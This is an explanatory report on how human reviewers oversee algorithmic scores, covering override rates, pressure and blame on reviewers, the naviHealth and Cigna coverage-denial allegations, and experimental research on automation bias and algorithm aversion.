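| Good model, careful reviewers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
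| Weak model, reviewers who notice only obvious errors | 200 | 50 | 0 | 150 |
| Weak model, reviewers who override at random | 200 | 10 | 40 | 230 |

The reviewers in the first office correct every mistake. Those in the third make decisions worse, because even a weak model's outputs are mostly correct, so a random override usually replaces a right answer with a wrong one. All three offices could truthfully tell a regulator that their staff override the model in one case out of 20.

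The override rate is more informative if the organisation also has an independent estimate of how often the model is wrong. Reviewers can't catch more errors than the number of times they override the model, so the share of errors they catch can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate. At the invented employer, 145 of the dashboard's 750 recommendations were wrong, or about 19%. If the manager overrode 5% of the 750, they caught at most about a quarter of the errors, even if every override was right.

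By the same reasoning, the Polish figure is hard to attribute to careful review. If advisers changed fewer than 1% of the categories and still caught at least half of the errors, the algorithm must have been wrong in fewer than 2% of cases. That would be remarkably accurate for software that sorted unemployed people into three groups. But there is no agreed way to decide which category was right for a given person, so nobody can measure the error rate directly, and an adviser may have left a category alone because no other seemed clearly better.

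VioGén's one-way rule further limits which errors officers can correct. If half of the software's errors were overestimates, officers who spotted every underestimate would still correct only half of all errors. The rule may well be wise, because underestimating the danger to a victim can be fatal, while overestimating it mostly uses up police time. But a 95% agreement rate is partly a result of the rule.

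A high override rate alone also doesn't show whether reviewers are judging well. The Utah judges who went against about half of the bail recommendations may have been correcting a poor formula or replacing good advice with harsher habits. To find out, someone has to know which outputs were wrong, for instance by putting cases with known errors into the queue.

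## How reviewers are pressed to agree with a score

Reviewers are under pressure to agree with a model whenever disagreeing would leave them worse off than agreeing. Caseworkers using the Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, have to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation, so disagreeing takes them a few extra minutes. Other reviewers could lose more, such as a bonus or even their job. This pressure can exist even if nobody intends it and no manager tells reviewers to follow the score.

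A reviewer under pressure may know that a score is wrong and follow it anyway. This differs from automation bias, in which the reviewer follows a wrong output in good faith. The case records look the same, but the remedies differ. A course on the model's weaknesses may help someone who trusts it too much, but it does little for someone who already thinks a score is wrong and is afraid to say so. To learn which problem it has, an organisation could ask its reviewers, in confidence, how often they accept a score they believe is wrong.

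### Where the pressure comes from

An agreement target puts the most direct pressure on reviewers. It may set a minimum share of cases in which they should follow the model, or limit how far their decisions can differ from its predictions. Every departure from the score then counts against the reviewer, even when it is justified.

Caseloads and time limits discourage disagreement, even when they apply equally to every case, because disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. Suppose a reviewer has an average of four minutes per case, and needs two minutes to accept a recommendation and ten to reject one. Each rejection uses up the time saved on three acceptances, so the reviewer can reject at most a quarter of the recommendations, even if half of them are wrong.

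Appraisal and pay can give reviewers a personal reason to agree with a score, even when the performance measure doesn't involve the model. For example, a bonus based on the number of cases closed per month rewards agreement if agreeing is faster.

Reviewers may also expect unequal blame when a decision goes wrong. A judge who releases someone with a high risk score may have to explain the decision if that person commits a crime, while a judge who detains someone who would not have committed one will probably never hear about the mistake. A reviewer who followed the score can also use it as an excuse. But Green warns that agencies blame front-line staff for a model's errors, which implies that following a score isn't always safe either.

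### A small model of blame

Adding blame to the earlier calculation about effort shows how the two together affect a reviewer who is unsure about a score. The example again uses invented numbers, and it assumes that the reviewer thinks only about their own effort and blame.

Let q be the reviewer's estimate of the probability that the score is wrong, and k the extra effort of overriding it. Let b1 be the blame for overriding a correct score, and b2 the blame for following a wrong one, both in the same units as the effort. The reviewer who overrides always pays k, and also pays b1 if the score was right, so the expected cost is k + (1 − q) × b1. The expected cost of following the score is q × b2. Overriding is therefore cheaper only if

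q > (k + b1) / (b1 + b2).

With equal blame and no extra effort, a reviewer must be more than 50% sure that the score is wrong before overriding it. If b1 is 4, b2 is 1 and k is 0.5, that threshold is 90%, so a reviewer who is 80% sure that the score is wrong will still follow it. The table shows how much different remedies would change the threshold.

| Arrangement | b1 | b2 | k | Bar for overriding |
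|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 90% |
| Overriding takes no extra effort | 4 | 1 | 0 | 80% |
| Less blame for wrong overrides | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| More blame for wrongly following | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 56% |
| Equal blame and no extra effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| No blame for wrong overrides | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| No blame for either mistake | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Overriding never pays |

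Improving the form alone leaves the bar at 80%, because most of the pressure in this example comes from blame. Removing all blame doesn't help either, because the effort of overriding would still discourage reviewers from doing it, and nothing would discourage them from agreeing. Protecting only those who override can also go too far. If overriding took no effort and carried no blame, the bar would be zero, and a nervous reviewer would be safest overriding everything.

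An agreement target works like extra effort in this model, because it penalizes the reviewer for every override, right or wrong. From the starting point, a target that adds another 0.5 to k raises the bar to 100%. If it adds more, the reviewer is worse off overriding even when certain that the score is wrong.

Blame also depends on whether anyone notices the mistake. Suppose a supervisor would impose 4 units of blame for either kind of mistake, but notices every wrong override and only one in ten wrong agreements. The reviewer then expects 4 units of blame for a wrong override (b1) and 0.4 for a wrong agreement (b2). With k at 0.5, the bar is again above 100%, even though the supervisor would blame both mistakes equally if they were noticed.

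Training and clearer explanations help the reviewer judge whether a score is wrong, so they change q but not the bar. The reviewer's conscience does lower the bar. In the starting case, it falls from 90% to 63% if the reviewer would regret either kind of mistake enough to add 5 units to both b1 and b2. Many nurses and caseworkers presumably care this much, so they probably give in less readily than the model predicts.

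### nH Predict at naviHealth

The most detailed public allegations of a target for agreeing with a score concern naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group, a large US health insurer, bought in 2020. naviHealth manages care after hospital stays for Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people. Its tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with a database of about six million others to estimate, among other things, how many days the patient will need in a skilled nursing facility, which provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

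UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes two groups of reviewers. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, work with patients and facilities and can approve further care. If a coordinator can't establish that more days are medically necessary, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and the only staff allowed to deny coverage.

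The alleged target applied to the coordinators, whom news reports call case managers. According to Ars Technica, which drew on documents obtained by the health news site STAT, naviHealth told them in 2022 to keep stays within 3% of the days the algorithm predicted, and narrowed this to 1% in 2023. For a predicted stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. STAT's *Denied by AI*, a summary of its investigation, calls this an overall target, so short stays for some patients could offset a long stay for another. But the target would still leave little slack. If it applied to a coordinator's average over 50 patients with predicted stays of 16 days each, the slack would be eight days in 800, and one patient who needed ten extra days would use it all up.

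Staff told STAT that they risked discipline or dismissal if they missed the target. One former case manager, Amber Lynch, said that naviHealth had fired her for missing it and for falling behind on paperwork. Her account doesn't show which reason mattered more. The Association of Health Care Journalists, describing the same investigation, adds that some employees argued for more time for patients, but the company's physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm. If that is accurate, those employees had concluded that the prediction was wrong, so automation bias can't explain what they did. The physicians could have deferred because they were under pressure, trusted the tool, or agreed with its prediction.

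Eight plaintiffs, including the estate of Gene Lokken, make broader claims in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, stopped paying for his care after about 19 days, and his family paid for nearly a year until he died. The complaint alleges that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement and disciplined or dismissed employees who deviated from the tool. The plaintiffs make part of this claim "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for what their clients believe but can't yet prove. In their *Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), they add that the company evaluated coordinators directly on how closely they followed the tool's outputs.

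UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. A naviHealth spokesperson told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only", intended to help plan a patient's discharge. In its court filing, the company says that medical directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. It also offered documents to show that the directors' pay doesn't depend on how many requests they approve or deny.

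One patient's records provide some evidence against the claim that physicians don't use the predictions. The STAT reporters Ross and Herman obtained the records of a patient named Walter, whose insurer had hired naviHealth. Two days before payment was denied, a naviHealth medical director cited the predicted 16.6 days in asserting that she no longer met the coverage criteria. The director also gave a clinical reason, that she had recovered enough, so the records don't show whether the prediction decided the case. Walter also had a different insurer, so her case can't establish what happened to UnitedHealthcare's members.

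Coordinators could have been under pressure even if the company's account of the physicians is true. UnitedHealth accepts that coordinators use nH Predict to help schedule reviews of a patient's need for care, although it leaves the final schedule to their clinical judgement. At each review, the coordinator either approves more days or refers the case to a physician, who may end coverage. A coordinator with a target therefore has a reason to refer a patient on the predicted date instead of approving another week. The prediction could influence when coverage ends even if the physician never looks at it.

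The plaintiffs' statistics are weaker evidence of pressure than they may seem. The often repeated "90% error rate" is the alleged share of appealed denials that were reversed. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among all denials could be much lower. A wrong denial also doesn't necessarily mean that nH Predict was wrong. The claim that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal comes from research on a different kind of insurance. Patients appealed about 12% of denied requests for advance approval across Medicare Advantage in 2023, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter by a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry. Even at 12%, most wrong denials would probably go unnoticed, so a reviewer would have little to fear from following a wrong prediction.

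The plaintiffs also cite a Senate report showing that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The insurer began using naviHealth's services in 2019, so the timing fits the plaintiffs' theory. But the report also covers other tools, and the increase alone doesn't show how much nH Predict contributed.

No court has decided whether the allegations are true. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let two contract claims continue over the insurer's written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued on 9 March, then required the company to hand over records dating back to November 2017 of how it appraised, paid and disciplined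 coordinators and medical directors. UnitedHealth had objected that coordinators' performance measures were irrelevant because coordinators don't deny care. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins found these records "directly relevant", but postponed the question of whether nH Predict decides coverage. As of October 2026, the court had not certified a class. The personnel records could establish whether the target affected anyone's appraisal, which news reports and the complaint alone can't.

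### Cigna's PxDx reviews

The reporting on Cigna, another large US insurer, is about how quickly its doctors review claims. Its PxDx system is a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepts for particular diagnoses. Software flags claims that don't match the list, and a company doctor signs the denials. PxDx is closer to a fixed rule than to a model that makes predictions about patients, but the doctor is in much the same position as any reviewer who is shown an automated recommendation.

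In 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents showing that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 claims through its PxDx review system in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said that doctors signed the denials in batches without seeing any patient records.

Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard with the number of PxDx cases they had handled. One doctor had 121,000 denials in two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed. The scorecard rewards fast signing, since a doctor who stopped to request a file would fall behind colleagues who didn't. But if the former employees are right, pressure explains only part of the problem, because a doctor who sees no records wouldn't be a meaningful reviewer even without a scorecard.

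Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that the process lets doctors reject claims without examining them. According to the company, PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also pointed out that these reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays, not whether the patient gets care. A Cigna spokesperson told Becker's (*Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*) that the company "categorically" disagreed with the description of its process. Cigna did not answer ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

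Alan Muney, the doctor who developed the system, defended it on cost. Reviewing a claim by hand can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list, and Muney argued that everyone gains when insurers avoid paying for unnecessary care. This is a fair argument against expensive reviews of cheap tests, but it doesn't justify denying claims unread. Cigna could pay them instead, as it had done with one nerve test before adding it to the list. The company expected adding that test to produce more than 17,800 extra denials and save about $2.4 million a year.

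Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, did appeal. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, and an independent reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. Few patients would go to that much trouble over $350, so the doctor who signed the denial seldom learns of mistakes of this kind.

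The company also set time limits for cases its doctors did open. Dashboards from early 2022 showed limits of four minutes for a request for advance approval and four and a half for a hospital discharge decision, according to a ProPublica story republished by PNHP, a doctors' group that campaigns for public health insurance. Debby Day, then a medical director at Cigna, recalled colleagues saying they couldn't do the cases well in four minutes. In ProPublica's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024), she described denying requests as the way to "hit your numbers". A time limit favours the answer that takes the least work, which by her account was a denial. At four minutes each, the 300,000 PxDx denials would have taken 20,000 hours, or about 60 doctors working full time for the two months.

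The Hospitalist reports that Cigna members have sued over PxDx in California, alleging that the company breached the state's requirement of a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. The case was still pending in October 2026. The reported speeds come from company documents, but no court has found the process unlawful.

### What the law requires

Medicare's regulator, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, issued a rule in April 2023 that addresses decisions like those at naviHealth. For coverage from January 2024, a Medicare Advantage insurer must base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, the treating doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. In guidance from February 2024, the regulator said that an insurer may use software to predict a length of stay but can't end care on that prediction alone, and that someone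 must reassess the patient's condition first.

The rule came too late to apply to most of the events in the UnitedHealth lawsuit, which concerns denials from 2022 to March 2024. The surviving claims also depend on the insurer's own contract documents, so the case won't directly test whether the company complied with the rule.

California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, covers algorithms and other software that state-regulated health insurers use to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's own circumstances. The law's wording is broad enough to cover a simple matching list. A doctor who signed denials in batches without seeing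 any records would almost certainly violate it.

Both laws specify who must decide and what they must consider. Neither bans agreement targets or sets a minimum time per case, so they affect the pressure on reviewers only indirectly. In the model above, the threat of a fine raises the insurer's cost of following a wrong prediction. That threat raises b2 for the reviewer only if the insurer gives the reviewer a reason to avoid such errors, for example by checking denials as carefully as approvals. An insurer that kept a 1% target would struggle to show that it judged each patient individually, but a regulator would first have to find out about the target.

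Binns and Gallo's *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 ICO blog post on meaningful review, advises that reviewers must be confident they won't be penalised for overriding a system's output, according to a summary by the legal blog Data Protection Report. The post was an early contribution to a framework for auditing AI and isn't binding. But it implies that review may not be meaningful, even if the reviewer has full formal power to disagree, when using that power would damage their career.

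Employers can follow this advice and still criticise careless work. They can criticise a reviewer who overrode a score without opening the file, as long as they also criticise one who accepted a score without opening it. They would then be judging how reviewers handled the case, not whether reviewers agreed with the model.

### When consistency is a fair demand

Managers have good reason to care about differences between reviewers. If two patients with the same injury and needs get 12 and 20 days of care because they have different coordinators, at least one has been treated unfairly. The same is true of jobseekers and people on bail. A manager who lets reviewers follow their own standards, in the name of independence, makes the outcome depend partly on who reviews the case. A shared score can reduce these differences, and a target is an obvious way to make reviewers take it seriously.

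Closeness to the score is a poor measure of consistency among reviewers. Suppose a model regularly underestimates how long patients who live alone need to recover, and all ten reviewers in an office add four days for these patients. The reviewers are consistent with one another but miss the office's target for agreement with the model. If they gave in and followed the model to meet the target, patients who live alone would regularly go home too early.

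A fairer approach is to compare reviewers with one another. This works only if they get similar cases, which the organisation can arrange by assigning cases at random. Suppose two reviewers each handle 200 randomly assigned cases, and one overrides 8 scores while the other overrides 32. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so they are probably applying different standards. The numbers don't show whose standard is better. To find out, the manager could have both decide the same 20 files separately and then discuss the ones they disagree on. They may discover that one reviewer knows something useful about the model, or that the written standard is vague.

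The comparison must cover low override rates as well as high ones, because a reviewer who never overrides a score can be as far from the office's standard as one who does so constantly. It must also allow for chance. If the normal range is 5% to 15%, a reviewer whose true override rate is 10% will fall outside it in nearly a quarter of 50-case batches. Punishing everyone outside the range would therefore punish many reviewers for chance variation, and a reviewer close to the upper limit at the end of the month would have a reason to accept the next wrong score.

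A range can still be useful if going outside it only leads someone to read a sample of the reviewer's files, and pay and appraisal are affected only if those files show poor work. Overrides based on a fact the model never received, such as stairs in a patient's home, shouldn't count towards the range. On these terms, an insurer could keep predicted lengths of stay as a planning aid. Coordinators would have to show why their patients needed the time if they stayed much longer than predicted, or that they were ready to go if they always left on the predicted day.

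## Automation bias in people who review model output

Automation bias can mislead a reviewer even when nobody presses them to agree with the software. Suppose software marks a benefit claim as probable fraud because two claimants share a bank account. The caseworker sees the mark, takes the shared account as proof and refuses the claim. Without the mark, the caseworker would have noticed in the file that one claimant is the other's carer.

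This caseworker has made an error of commission, which means acting on a wrong output. An error of omission means missing something because the system didn't flag it. If the software finds no undeclared income, for example, the caseworker may read past a payslip that would otherwise have stood out. In both examples the caseworker opened the file. If the organisation filters out unflagged files so that nobody opens them, missing the information in them has little to do with the reviewer's psychology.

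### Measuring the bias

People also make mistakes without a model, so the number of wrong outputs that reviewers accept doesn't measure automation bias. The measure has to be a comparison:

automation bias = error rate with the wrong output shown − rate of the same error with no output shown.

The table shows why the second rate matters, using two invented offices.

| Office | Errors when reviewers see the wrong output | Same errors when they see no output | Automation bias |
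|---|---|---|---|
| Clear files | 60% | 10% | 50 points |
| Confusing files | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

Reviewers in both offices catch 40% of the model's errors. In the first office, the output causes most of the remaining mistakes, so it makes sense to change how reviewers use it. In the second, reviewers would have made nearly all of those mistakes without the output, so better case files would help more. An organisation can estimate how often reviewers would err without the output by hiding it on a random sample of cases.

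*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) reports an August 2026 experiment in which investors, rather than employees reviewing cases, chose between two virtual funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund reduced the share of correct choices by almost 30 percentage points, and one that promoted the better fund increased it by over 20.

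A large automation bias doesn't prove that a reviewer is behaving unreasonably. Suppose a tool is right in 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer working alone is right in 85. If the reviewer always follows the tool, the number of mistakes falls from 15 to 5. But on the 5 cases where the tool is wrong, the reviewer's error rate may rise from 15% to 100%, an automation bias of 85 points. Following the tool is still the better policy unless the reviewer can tell which outputs are wrong. Reliance becomes hard to justify when the reviewer could easily have spotted the error, for instance because a document in the file contradicts the score.

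### Complacency, aversion and selective adherence

Complacency means that a reviewer stops checking a tool's output because the tool is usually right. *Computer Says No* (2021) treats it separately from automation bias. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, uses the terms interchangeably because researchers disagree about where one ends and the other begins. The distinction is still useful to an organisation, because making caseworkers open the page with the payslip would help a complacent caseworker who never turns to it, but not one who reads the payslip and explains it away because the software cleared the claim.

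Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people give good algorithmic advice too little weight. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes both as observed tendencies in people who work with algorithms. The same person can show both. For example, a reviewer who moves a third of the way towards every score, when two thirds would be best, uses the advice too little on average but still makes some mistakes by following wrong scores.

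Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. A manager who accepts low scores for applicants from one ethnic group and questions the same scores for others may have an ordinary overall override rate. The organisation has to compare overrides between groups to find the pattern.

### The flight simulator experiments

Much of the research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the instruments. Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker. About half had an aid that announced these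 events and recommended a response.

The aid failed to flag six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have avoided every error by checking them. On average, students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unflagged events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Automation bias, measured as the difference in miss rates, was about 38 percentage points. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions.

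The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Evidently, people can know that a tool makes mistakes and still not check it.

Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.68 for students without it. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. At these rates, the aid would have reduced the total number of correct responses if it had failed on more than about a fifth of the events, assuming the students reacted in the same way.

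This task is very different from reviewing benefit claims. The students had one hand on a joystick and about ten seconds to notice each gauge. A caseworker usually has longer, but doesn't have an instrument that is always right, as the students did. The experiment may therefore overstate the effect of divided attention and understate how hard it is to recognise a mistake in a real file.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

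Radiologists read mammograms in an experiment much as they do in a clinic, which makes their results more relevant. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for suspected breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

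| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group was right less than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The table doesn't show the size of the automation bias because, as Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers had no comparison with radiologists reading without AI. If the inexperienced group would have been right 60% of the time unaided, for example, right suggestions would account for 20 points of the gap and wrong ones for 40. The suggestions were also wrong in nearly a third of the cases, which would be unusual in a working system.

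AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, a trade press report, describes another mammography study, in which readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detect) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave no warning. Eye tracking showed that they looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so at least part of the problem was a failure to look. The effect in a clinic depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it missed ten cancers in 100, a 32-point drop in sensitivity on those ten would leave about three more undetected, and the AI's help with the other 90 could outweigh that.

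Feedback doesn't necessarily correct automation bias. In a study published in *PLOS Digital Health* in July 2026, physicians treated a series of fictitious patients whom an AI system had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive, and the physicians could have learned this from the results they saw. They still tended to trust the classification over the results, according to Digital Health Insights. Because the patients were simple inventions, the physicians had little of the clinical knowledge they would normally use, but few reviewers in offices get any feedback.

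Doctors don't defer to AI in every setting. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found no average improvement in their performance. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent evidence, when both may rest on the same features of an image. If both rest on the same shadow, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Extra information about the patient did improve performance, which suggests that a reviewer's contribution depends partly on having facts the model lacks.

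### Hiring and lending

A larger study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made 12 consecutive choices between two applicants for a job or a loan.

The applicants were real people from an earlier stage of the study. The "job" was to add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes, and the "loan" was money the borrower could choose to return or keep. Professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. One group decided without AI grades. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality, and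 a third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and strongly favoured men.

Professionals chose the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, even when the gap in grades was large. Choosing at random would have given 50%. Most would have earned more by following the AI every time, and Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was algorithm aversion. According to a European Commission account of the project (2024), overseers "largely ignored AI advice".

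The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women. With the fair AI, they favoured neither sex, and with the generic AI, they favoured men. The generic AI also made them less likely to choose Italian applicants, and they followed its advice as often as the fair AI's. A small influence in the same direction over thousands of decisions can therefore produce discrimination, even when most reviewers rely mainly on their own judgement.

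The participants had the right professional background, but the decisions were simpler than those they make at work. They had no CV or credit history to examine, and the job in the hiring task was only five minutes of addition. They had also stated which characteristics they preferred before seeing any advice, which may have made them stick to those preferences. In later discussions, participants thought the set-up was relevant to their work but questioned the choice of characteristics and how the AI graded them.

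*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), an American experiment with CVs, found much stronger effects. It analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios completed by 528 people recruited online. In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three candidates for interview. Two qualified candidates were white, two were from one other racial group, and the fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. The researchers used names and student societies to signal race, and had checked that the qualified CVs were of similar quality.

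Each participant first completed one scenario without AI, then three with AI recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate different degrees of racial bias. The table shows the estimated chance that a participant chose more white than non-white candidates.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Usually favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
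| Always favour white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Usually favour non-white candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 9% | 14% |

For high-status jobs, the most biased recommendations moved participants' choices by about 40 points in either direction. Thinking the advice was poor gave participants limited protection from its influence. When the AI always favoured non-white candidates for these jobs, participants who called its recommendations poor were still 44.6% less likely to prefer white candidates than they had been without AI.

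The design probably overstates how often people would follow the AI when it made a clear error. Since the fifth candidate was unqualified, the participant was effectively deciding which of four similar candidates to leave out. Following the AI settled that choice and had no downside that the participant could see. Each person also saw only three sets of recommendations, too few to reveal a reliable pattern of racial bias. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, by contrast, applicants differed in ways the professionals cared about.

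Close calls are common in real recruitment, though, and four minutes for five CVs is not unusually hurried. The participants were less typical, since they were online volunteers, many with only a little hiring experience, who would never have to explain a choice to a colleague or a rejected candidate. The results are probably most relevant to a manager choosing quickly among applicants who all look suitable.

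### Public services and schools

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on whether people trust an algorithm more than a human adviser in public decisions. In the first, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. The researchers found no sign that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert.

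This comparison tests whether people follow an algorithm more than an expert, while the flight simulator study tested whether they make more mistakes with advice than without it. People may follow both advisers equally and still make more mistakes than they would with no advice, in which case replacing the model with a human adviser wouldn't solve the problem.

The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The third repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants and found no such difference. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran it shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results. They suggest that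 the scandal had made the civil servants more alert, which is plausible, but the experiment had no comparison group from before the scandal. Participants judged short descriptions of invented people, without the files or colleagues that officials normally have.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts a piece of student work with a deliberately wrong mark, either too harsh or too lenient. They labelled the mark as coming from either a person or an AI. According to Silicon Canals, the experts were 1,339 working teachers in Greece. In one version, the ticks on the page added up to eight points but the mark beside them was five, so the teachers could have found the error by adding up the ticks.

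PsyPost reports that teachers who checked AI marks in an exercise said they distrusted AI but accepted its harsh errors. Harsh errors are more worrying than lenient ones for people with low scores, because a reviewer is often their only protection against a mark that is too low. Teachers check marks as part of their job, so the exercise is fairly realistic, although a real student would have had a name and a record of earlier work.

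The university admissions and bail trials found that scores had little effect, so scores may influence real decisions less than most of these experiments suggest. However, those trials didn't measure the effect of wrong scores separately. The laboratory figures are better evidence about which conditions make automation bias likely than about how many mistakes a particular office makes.

### Warnings and training

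The evidence for warnings, explanations and other remedies comes from simulations, literature reviews and researchers' reasoning. None of the experiments in this section tested a remedy on reviewers deciding real cases.

The simplest remedy is to tell reviewers about the bias. Skitka tried this in a second experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions, another that they had to, and a third that people tend to rely too much on such aids and make specific kinds of error as a result. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

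| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Told about automation bias | 2.59 |

The training about the bias reliably reduced errors of commission, by about a third, but participants who received it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. It had no effect on errors of omission. The order to check, the "Verify" prompts and the presence of a second person had no detectable effect on either kind of error. The second person had to solve arithmetic problems as well as monitor, much as a second reviewer in an office usually has their own caseload.

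The students took the test within minutes of the training, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effect would last. The results also cover only the errors the aid caused. Training might also make people reject more correct instructions, so an organisation that uses it should count both kinds of error.

A warning about a particular tool may not be enough either. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, professionals with the generic AI were warned that it used gender and nationality and that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. They still followed it as often as others followed the fair AI. The warning may have had some effect, since no group used the generic AI without it for comparison, but the AI still influenced decisions enough to disadvantage women.

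Wilson and colleagues examined a form of unconscious bias training in which some participants took an implicit association test before they read the CVs. The test measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. These participants' choices appeared to follow racial stereotypes less, by up to 13 percentage points, but none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, the test addresses racial prejudice and wouldn't obviously help a reviewer notice other problems, such as a model misreading a date.

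### Explanations

An explanation such as "no payslip received since May" should in principle help a caseworker find mistakes, because they can compare it with the file, while a score of 82 gives them nothing to check. But Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make a system more acceptable to its users without making their decisions more accurate or reducing automation bias. Explanations that are too technical or too simple can even increase misplaced trust, especially among less experienced people who know little about AI.

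One likely reason is that an explanation can persuade reviewers even when they can't check it. Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant because of "limited evidence of sustained commitment". This sounds like the judgement of someone who has read the CV, so the manager may remember the applicant's short jobs and forget the one that lasted six years. The manager could check a plainer reason, such as "three jobs in the past two years", in seconds.

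Language models make fluent explanations easy to produce. *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a post on Okoone's company blog, describes an experiment in which narrative explanations made people less likely to correct a model's errors. This second-hand account is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the pattern Romeo and Conti found.

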